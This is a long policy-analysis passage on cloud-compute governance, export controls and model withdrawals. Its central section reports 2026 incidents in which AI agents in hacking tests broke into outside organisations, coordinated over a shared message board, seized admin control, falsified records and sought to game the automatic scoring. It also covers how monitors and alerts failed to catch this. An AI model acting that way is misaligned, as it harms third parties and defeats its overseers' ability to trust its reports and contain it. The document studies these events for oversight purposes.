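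*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, the executive order behind the AI reports had been revoked, but the 2021 order still supported the identity checks.

Congress has since taken up a related problem. Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. Cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill's Senate sponsors said in December 2025 that the Bureau "has no authority to require a license" for such rentals (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025).

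The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (Congressional Record, 2026) on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Bureau control remote use of restricted chips where national security requires it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the Bureau would decide which chips, countries and uses to cover. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the policy institute IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

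The Senate still hadn't passed the bill by 17 November 2026. On 16 November, the Bureau issued its own interim rule tightening controls on remote access to advanced chips and servers, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A company challenging the rule could quote the senators, who had said the Bureau needed a new law first.

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to police the compute providers. It reportedly won't sell chips to a company that rents more than half of its GPUs to Chinese firms, though one that rents them 49% would presumably still qualify. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the bank JPMorgan expects that enforcing the bill could mean requiring Asian cloud companies to verify their customers and obtain licences.

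Restrictions of this kind depend on where a customer comes from, so they could stop a harmless Chinese start-up from renting chips while doing nothing about a reckless American developer. They also work only as well as providers' identity checks, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information they give when they sign up. For the largest customers, the researchers suggest the more thorough checks that banks make on risky clients, including checks on who ultimately owns the company.

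### What Microsoft could see of a military customer

In 2025 Microsoft had to decide whether Israel's defence ministry was breaking its rules against using Microsoft's services for mass surveillance of civilians. It had to do this without reading what the ministry had stored.

Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review in May, after press reports that the Israeli military was using the company's cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents, and found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken the terms of service or used the technology to harm people. Microsoft also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

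On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services.

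Smith wrote that the investigators had examined business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. He wrote that this supported "elements" of The Guardian's report. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek went further, saying the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith did not claim that, and business records alone could hardly have proved it, because they can show that a customer stored a great deal of data in the Netherlands but not that the data were phone calls.

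The investigators never opened the customer's files. Smith wrote that "we do not access our customers' content in this type of investigation", and he thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments are a different obstacle from the one Microsoft described in May, when it said it could not see into other companies' clouds.

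In Heim and colleagues' terms, Microsoft's record keeping worked once someone had told the company what to look for. Its own review in May had found no problem. Its enforcement came too late to affect the recordings, if the press reports are right. The Guardian, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, reported that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, some weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment.

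Microsoft closed the matter in June 2026 with *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its findings unchanged. It promised better checks before it signs national-security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply, clearer guidance for staff, closer attention to employees who hold foreign security clearances, and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. All five measures concern Microsoft's own staff and procedures, and none would help it see more of what its customers do.

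Employees may still be a useful source. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report by Globes, an Israeli newspaper, that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli office was open enough with headquarters about what the ministry was doing. If the office did withhold information, some Microsoft employees already knew part of what headquarters did not.

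Outsiders can't check much of this. The EFF, a digital rights group, complained in a May 2026 post that Microsoft hadn't explained exactly which services it had suspended. The ministry remains a customer, though JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, also citing Globes, reports that some Israeli defence work has moved to Amazon and Google.

### Does concentration help?

Heim and colleagues regard the small number of large compute providers as an advantage. A regulator can supervise a few companies more easily than hundreds, and a customer who wants to split up a job has fewer providers to split it among. But they admit that new duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and give the biggest clouds still more power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already take about three fifths of cloud spending, and a compliance department costs Amazon a much smaller share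 of its revenue than it would cost a neocloud entering the market.

The researchers expect the effect on competition to be limited, because their scheme would apply only to providers with very large AI data centres and to jobs that cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That is reasonable as long as the threshold stays high. The American proposal of 2024 covered far more than AI, which shows how easily such a scheme could grow.

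The Microsoft case also suggests that enforcement doesn't depend on a concentrated market. The three largest clouds already dominated the market, yet the unit reportedly planned to move from one to another. If the law had given Amazon the same duties as Microsoft, the unit would have gained little by moving. That would be as true with twenty providers as with three, provided they shared what they knew. Customers could still go abroad, so Heim and colleagues discuss making a country's access to advanced chips conditional on adopting similar rules, though they warn that this could damage the American chip industry.

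A provider's other business interests may be a bigger problem. A provider that competes with its customer, as Google and SpaceX do with Anthropic, would benefit from records showing when the customer starts a large training run and how large it is. It might also be quick to call the run suspicious. A provider that owns shares in its customer would be tempted to overlook suspicious runs instead. Heim and colleagues say that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since both profit when the developer moves fast. They suggest rules to keep providers and customers sufficiently independent, and antitrust action against the closest partnerships.

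Many large developers have no outside provider to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which probably rely mostly on chips owned by their own corporate groups, used about half of the compute of the five developers that Epoch AI compared. Even less compute will be subject to outside checks if OpenAI and Anthropic buy their own hardware. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use, but a company that reports on itself isn't an independent check. They propose inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of who buys advanced chips. An inspector could at least use the register and the formula above to calculate the most that a company could have computed, without relying on the company's own count.

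### What customers would have to reveal

Usage records can reveal trade secrets even if they contain no text, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical measurements might expose details of a customer's data. They propose that providers keep most records to themselves and report a customer only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This may not reassure foreign customers. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 40,000 accounts.

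The researchers also want the law to specify when a provider must refuse a customer and to give the customer a way to appeal. Microsoft had no such law to apply. It wrote the terms, investigated the suspected breach and chose the penalty, although it let the ministry argue that its use was legitimate. Smith wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to offer. Another provider would be equally free to ignore a similar report.

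Confidential computing could reduce how much a customer has to reveal. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The chip can also produce a signed statement about what ran there. A developer could use that statement to prove to a regulator that it had run a required safety test on a model, or had kept a certain dataset out of its training, without handing over the model or the data.

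When Heim and colleagues wrote, several groups were developing software for such proofs, but nobody had fully tested them in commercial data centres. Heim and colleagues describe a 2023 method for verifying training data that still required the developer to share sensitive material with the verifier. Proofs about training were generally less advanced than proofs about tests on a finished model.

Confidential computing also depends on the customer's cooperation. A developer with nothing to hide could use it to satisfy a regulator, but a military unit storing intercepted phone calls would be very unlikely to volunteer proof of what its files contained. The protected area would also keep the provider from looking inside, even if it later had good reason to. The law would therefore have to make the proof a condition of renting the machines, and legislators would have to decide in advance what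 customers must prove.

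## Who noticed the AI agent incidents of 2026, and who could stop them?

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of unconnected organisations. In most of the known cases, a developer or its contractor was testing the agents' hacking skills, with the usual safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Those involved later published the dates of events, and some admitted what they had overlooked. The cases therefore show in unusual detail who held the evidence and who could have acted on it.

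In the table, a dash marks a missing detail.

| When | Whose model | Who ran it | Affected | Who noticed | Who heard, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Anthropic, in an environment built by the contractor Irregular | Three organisations | Anthropic, by 24 July | Irregular and the organisations Anthropic could reach, 27 July; the public, 30 July |
| 18 June | OpenAI | – | Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI learned of it in August | The Australian government, 10 September |
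| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | The public, 16 July; Hugging Face learned whose agents they were on 20 July |
| 25 to 28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Outside people and organisations | The institute, 28 July | OpenAI, 3 August; the public, 4 August |
| – | OpenAI | Irregular | One website | Irregular | OpenAI, 29 July; the public, 4 August |
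| – | Meta | Irregular | One company | – | The public, by 5 August |

Many of these discoveries followed from Hugging Face noticing one break-in. After Hugging Face reported it, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible and said so on 21 July. That prompted Anthropic to search its records. It found three more break-ins and told Irregular, which two days later told OpenAI about a similar case involving OpenAI's models. If Hugging Face had missed that break-in, several of the others might still be unknown.

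### The alarm at Hugging Face

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in from a combination of security alerts that its monitoring software had picked out using a language model. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after they had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend's alerts did not reach anyone that quickly.

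The company knew a good deal about what the intruder had done but not whose model it was. To find out more, its staff tried to analyse over 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. A company under attack may therefore need a model it can run itself, and it could easily fail to discover this until an attack happens.

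OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's security staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The files included access credentials for Hugging Face, which confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could have established the link as quickly from its own logs.

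The agents had also passed through machines at Modal, a company that rents out environments for running code. In a statement to Reuters quoted by Willison (2026), Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Modal could have closed the entry point, but the traffic would have looked like ordinary use of a customer's application. The host's machines were more useful afterwards, as a source of logs. Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* quotes a technical timeline in which Hugging Face describes matching the agents' logs on an outside code environment with logs from its own platform.

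The agents reached little that belonged to Hugging Face's customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage that lists five datasets, apparently connected with the tests, and some records of search queries.

### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI owned the model, ran the test and kept the logs, and it had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI writes in its incident report that in late May one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software service, and saw agents using the internet against the rules.

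On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, another alert led OpenAI to discover that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the gaps it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet by another route.

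Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI admits that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise at the time how significant the agents' messages were. But the staff who looked into the June alert had much of the evidence and advised against stopping. The danger was probably easy to mistake for a successful test, because a test of hacking skills is supposed to involve hacking.

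After OpenAI understood what had happened, it took more than a week to stop everything. It blocked the test on 20 July and had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family that it had overlooked, so even a developer with full control over its models may need time to find out which ones are running.

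OpenAI argues that its commercial products have protections the test lacked. When it ran the automatic reviewer from those products over some of the recorded attacks, the reviewer flagged many dangerous actions. In a separate experiment, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure around it. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them itself, after the event. A flag also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had an alert in June.

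### Tests in a contractor's environment

Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which developers' models can practise attacks. In one set of tests, the models had no internet access according to their instructions, but Irregular had left them connected by mistake, and neither it nor the developers noticed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had identified three incidents in six runs. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs of this incident, the model eventually identified the company as real, but it never stopped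 for that reason.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software into PyPI, a public library of programs, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's security systems removed the software after about an hour. This is the clearest case of a host stopping an agent. PyPI checks what people upload, so it could act without any information about the test. In the last incident, an unreleased Anthropic model broke into a company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped of its own accord.

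Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. For months, then, only people with access to the test records could have discovered them, and nobody had looked closely enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search later found a fourth case, from an environment built by the same contractor.

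The Medicare incident involved another kind of delay, between the company learning of an incident and reporting it. The government heard about the incident at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI had learned of it in August, between ten and forty days before the government did. The victims of Anthropic's earliest cases waited at least 88 days, counting from the end of April to 27 July, but Anthropic passed on its findings within three days of making them. Better monitoring would have shortened the wait in Anthropic's case, while a legal duty to report could have shortened the part of the Medicare delay that came after OpenAI knew.

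Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's reasons for missing the problem. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which involves thousands of simulations. Ordinary security software helps little, because it flags most of the attacks the models are supposed to carry out. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This made them hard to find in the logs, but checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have made that search unnecessary. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unsympathetic, saying in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

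OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 4 August that it had learned about its models' part from Irregular. Meta's case became public through the press. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). A Google case also came from an Irregular test.

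The same small firm may have suffered several of these attacks. Irregular writes that the fictional company's name matched a real web address, that different models attacked it, and that the incident involved a few of Irregular's customers. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have records only of what its own models did to the firm. Only Irregular was in a position to see that models from competing developers were attacking the same target.

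Irregular has not said how many incidents there were. It treats the publicly disclosed cases as one underlying issue because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that several incidents can have the same cause. He also pointed out that when Irregular said it had found no evidence of a breach, it was referring to its customers, the AI developers, and not to the firms their models attacked. The Record reported that Irregular hadn't said whether those firms knew. Irregular does say in its post that it ensured they were notified, but it gives no dates.

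According to Semafor, Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta calling for federal standards for such tests and a duty to disclose incidents.

### When the evaluator owns the machines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave agents internet access in a hacking exercise that began on 25 July so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Three days later, its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. Its staff used AISI's own logs and controls to stop the related tests and contain the activity within about an hour.

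UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected. It also committed to an independent review of its conduct.

In one of these actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access key that another developer's agent had left where anyone could find it. Neither developer would have seen all of this in its own records. OpenAI heard about it on 3 August, six days after AISI stopped the tests. OpenAI depended on AISI for the evidence, whereas an outside evaluator usually has to ask the developer for it.

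AISI is only partly independent because it needs developers to supply the models and, for tests like this one, to allow weaker safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for weaker safeguards or internet access. Stricter conditions might prevent another accident, but they would also give OpenAI more control over how outsiders test its models.

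A hospital can't use these figures to estimate how often a deployed agent will do something similar. AISI found unauthorised actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found them in six of 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, mainly because they measure different things. AISI counted repeated attempts at one exercise with the internet switched on, and Anthropic counted every run in which the model could have obtained access. Both rates may be higher than in customers' products, which normally have safeguards that the tests left out. But incidents may also be undercounted, because companies can disclose only what they have found, and the victims Anthropic reached had found nothing.

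### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

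The researchers had far more evidence than any customer would get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the models' full written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. At first they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set, covering the agents that had used the message board. With the new records, the researchers discovered on their last visit that a label in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent that had been directing many of the others.

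The researchers also disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to the test. The researchers think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, because many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fake a pass. If the researchers are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for breaking in.

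The three could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. These did not cover the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards or its handling of the incident. What is known about the missed warnings therefore comes largely from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

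Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the records contained output that agents had falsified, though the cases the researchers found were only small experiments. Their software missed at least one case they already knew about, so there may have been more. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system that held their messages, and OpenAI didn't copy those messages until the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed them in any important way, but can't rule it out. A log is better evidence if a copy is stored where the agent can't reach it. Hugging Face's own logs served that purpose for part of the attack.

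The researchers had so much text to read that they gave a large part of the work to AI agents, whose judgement they describe as significantly worse than a human researcher's. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use, though METR took no payment for the investigation. The model's safeguards interfered with the analysis at first, much as hosted models had blocked Hugging Face's staff. OpenAI switched the safeguards off for the researchers, but Hugging Face had received no such help while it was trying to work out who had attacked it.

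OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from the general scope and terms of the visit. It allowed thirty word-for-word extracts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. They also worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in", and say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and the detail they published about the agents' cheating is unflattering to OpenAI. But investigators who need a company's invitation to study its next incident have a reason to soften their criticism of this one.

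### A permanent place inside

METR wants investigations to go further, The Decoder reports, so that outsiders can trace bad behaviour back to a model's training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the records of Anthropic's three incidents and be able to question the models involved. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes the review as still only a plan. At OpenAI, the outside researchers could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model behind the attack.

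In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, work inside the companies. These evaluators could examine an alert when it arrived, instead of waiting weeks to reconstruct what happened from records the company had picked. How much that would help depends on terms the general pledges don't settle, such as whether the evaluators can search the logs themselves, and whether they can publish or warn a victim without the company's approval.

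An embedded evaluator might have seen the agents' message board on 27 June, the day of the alert, and understood it better than the staff on call. OpenAI would still have decided whether to stop the test if the evaluator could only advise. With the right to suspend a run, the evaluator could have done so two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

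## Who can cut off access to a model, and what happens then?

Withdrawing a model that is already on sale affects more people than stopping a test, because it disrupts everyone who has built something on the model and often their customers too. Developers regularly withdraw old models on a published schedule. In 2025 and 2026 they also cut off individual customers or threatened to. In June 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everybody.

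### Retirement with notice

OpenAI usually gives software firms six months' notice before it stops offering a model. On 11 June 2026 it announced that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would stop working on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Requests for GPT-5 after that date will return an error. Versions that customers have adapted with their own data will stop working on the same day.

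Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December, it redirects requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). The customer's program keeps working, but a model that nobody at the hospital has tested may be writing the discharge letters. An error would arguably be safer, because the doctors would notice it and could write the letters by hand. In a system that warns nurses of sepsis, an error would stop the warnings, so an untested replacement might do less harm.

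The replacement may also cost more. For customers of GPT-5 mini, moving to the successor OpenAI recommends quadruples the price of input and raises the price of output by 150%. Some users don't think the new models are better. GPT-5.6 is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December, and TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes a user who considers it the only model usable for cybersecurity research. OpenAI says it retires models to free computing power for newer ones.

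A software firm that buys Claude through a hosting platform has to track the platform's cutoff dates, because Amazon and Google set their own schedules. Six months' notice should be enough if switching takes three, as in the hospital example. Windsurf, Cursor and the users of Fable 5 all got less than six months.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 or the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing the models, and that evening it disabled both for all customers, including those on Bedrock.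 Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to sort its users by nationality, which it could not do at the time, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*.

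Suppose the hospital is in Ohio and one of its doctors is Canadian. Anthropic doesn't know about the doctor and may not know about the hospital. If the software firm used Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask Amazon, which would have to ask the firm, which would have to ask the hospital for its doctors' nationalities and then block some of them. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that the duty may also cover agents and internal tools that send requests to a model automatically, without anyone logging in. Anthropic couldn't identify most of the people the rule applied to, so it suspended access for everyone.

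According to the same article, this was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government's reasons are known mostly from second-hand accounts. Anthropic wrote that the letter "did not provide specific details", and that it understood the government to be concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone who bypassed those safeguards could use some of the hacking skills that Anthropic reserved for Mythos 5's approved partners. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, says the White House was also worried about China's access.

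Anthropic replied that the method was narrow. As it understood the evidence, someone had asked the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor weaknesses that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass, and that the US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. These are fair points, but they come from the company that wanted to sell the model, and a demonstration on easy targets doesn't show how far a skilled attacker could get. The government could have settled some of this by putting its evidence in writing.

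RANE also reports that the order came after Amazon gave the administration a report on the bypass. If that is right, the company that rents Anthropic its chips, sells its models and owns part of it also set off the shutdown. On its own, Amazon could have removed the models only from its Bedrock service, but its report to the government also affected Anthropic's, Google's and Microsoft's services. Its motive is unclear, since it profits from Claude's success.

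On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that exports of the models, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. Anthropic announced the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July (reproduced in Willison, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same date for the return.

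The interruption probably did less damage than its length suggests. A hospital that had to check whether a new model missed allergies would probably not have finished in three days, so it would still have been using an older one. Firms whose products switched automatically to the newest model were most at risk. The National Law Review advised customers to search their systems for every reference to the two models, including alternative names and fallback settings, and to consider sending requests for those models elsewhere.

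Investors' confidence seems to have recovered too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the order might make them less interested in Anthropic's planned share sale, but the sale went ahead in November. The same shutdown a year after release would have been far more serious, because hospitals and banks would have reorganized their work around the model by then.

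### A government stops buying

Some observers saw the June order as a continuation of an earlier dispute. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to sign without exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

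In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn explains that this required the military to stop using the company's models and barred defence contractors from using them in government contracts. A contractor could apparently keep Claude for its other customers, but it would have to maintain two versions of its product. Some contractors might find it easier to drop Claude, so Anthropic could lose their other business as well as the military's.

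The Pentagon has a reasonable case for its terms. An army that plans around a model doesn't want the supplier to object, perhaps in the middle of an operation, to a use the law allows. Suppliers sometimes act on such objections, as Microsoft did with the Israeli defence ministry. A government can also argue that legislators and courts should set the limits on its conduct, and that software companies have no mandate to do so.

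In Anthropic's favor, a law written before such models existed may permit uses that nobody has thought through, and the developer may know better than the buyer where the model is unreliable. A seller is also normally free to refuse a contract. The supply-chain designation is harder to defend than the decision to stop buying. If the Pentagon objected only to the contract terms, it could have bought from someone else without restricting what its contractors used.

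Kahn writes that David Sacks, until recently the administration's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of being "woke" and of using fear to win favourable regulation. Anthropic can cite these remarks to argue that the measures were a punishment, though the remarks don't prove why the Pentagon acted. In mid-June the company was still challenging the designation in federal court. The return of Fable 5 didn't settle that case, which concerns a different power.

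Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme concern for national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic was to blame because it had advertised its models as dangerous and the government had believed it.

### Windsurf and Cursor

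Developers can also withdraw their models from one customer while still selling them to everyone else. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, which makes AI software for programmers. Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power.

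Windsurf bought some capacity from other companies that hosted Claude, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf then fell through. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access after the start-up Cognition bought what remained of the company in July.

A year later OpenAI was in a similar position with Cursor, another programming tool, which it had supplied for nearly four years. SpaceX, which owns the rival Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Their contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, which it said was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new models in the meantime.

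OpenAI justified pulling its models from Cursor by pointing to the record of Elon Musk's companies. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. OpenAI's worry was reasonable, because a rival that runs a popular programming tool can collect a great deal of that output.

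OpenAI also had a commercial motive. The market-research company IDC (2026) argued that OpenAI would strengthen its own programming tool, Codex, by taking its models out of a leading alternative. The two motives are hard to separate, because either would have given OpenAI a reason to do the same thing.

Cursor's users could prepare by connecting a personal OpenAI account to Cursor, using OpenAI's Codex extension, or switching to another model that Cursor offered, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). A personal account would have worked for chat and for agents in the editor, but not for automatic code completion or cloud agents, and users would have paid for it separately.

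Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, played down the loss. Engadget reports him as saying that OpenAI served 5% of Cursor's customers, while Tom's Guide and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* give the 5% as a share of traffic. Either version suggests that Cursor could do without OpenAI, though Truell had good reason to present it that way. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. This was good business, and Anthropic also had reason to please SpaceX, which it depends on for chips.

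Cursor's users did not lose access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. OpenAI extended their access, without a new deadline according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that kept its models in the product (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement added the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model whose misuse had especially worried OpenAI in August.

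OpenAI says the agreement contains stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but has not described them. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. Clubic repeats unconfirmed speculation from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its share sale and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing power to OpenAI.

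### Notice, substitutes and lasting loss

The table leaves a dash where a detail is missing.

| Who lost access, or nearly did | Who decided, and on what basis | Notice | Substitutes | Lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
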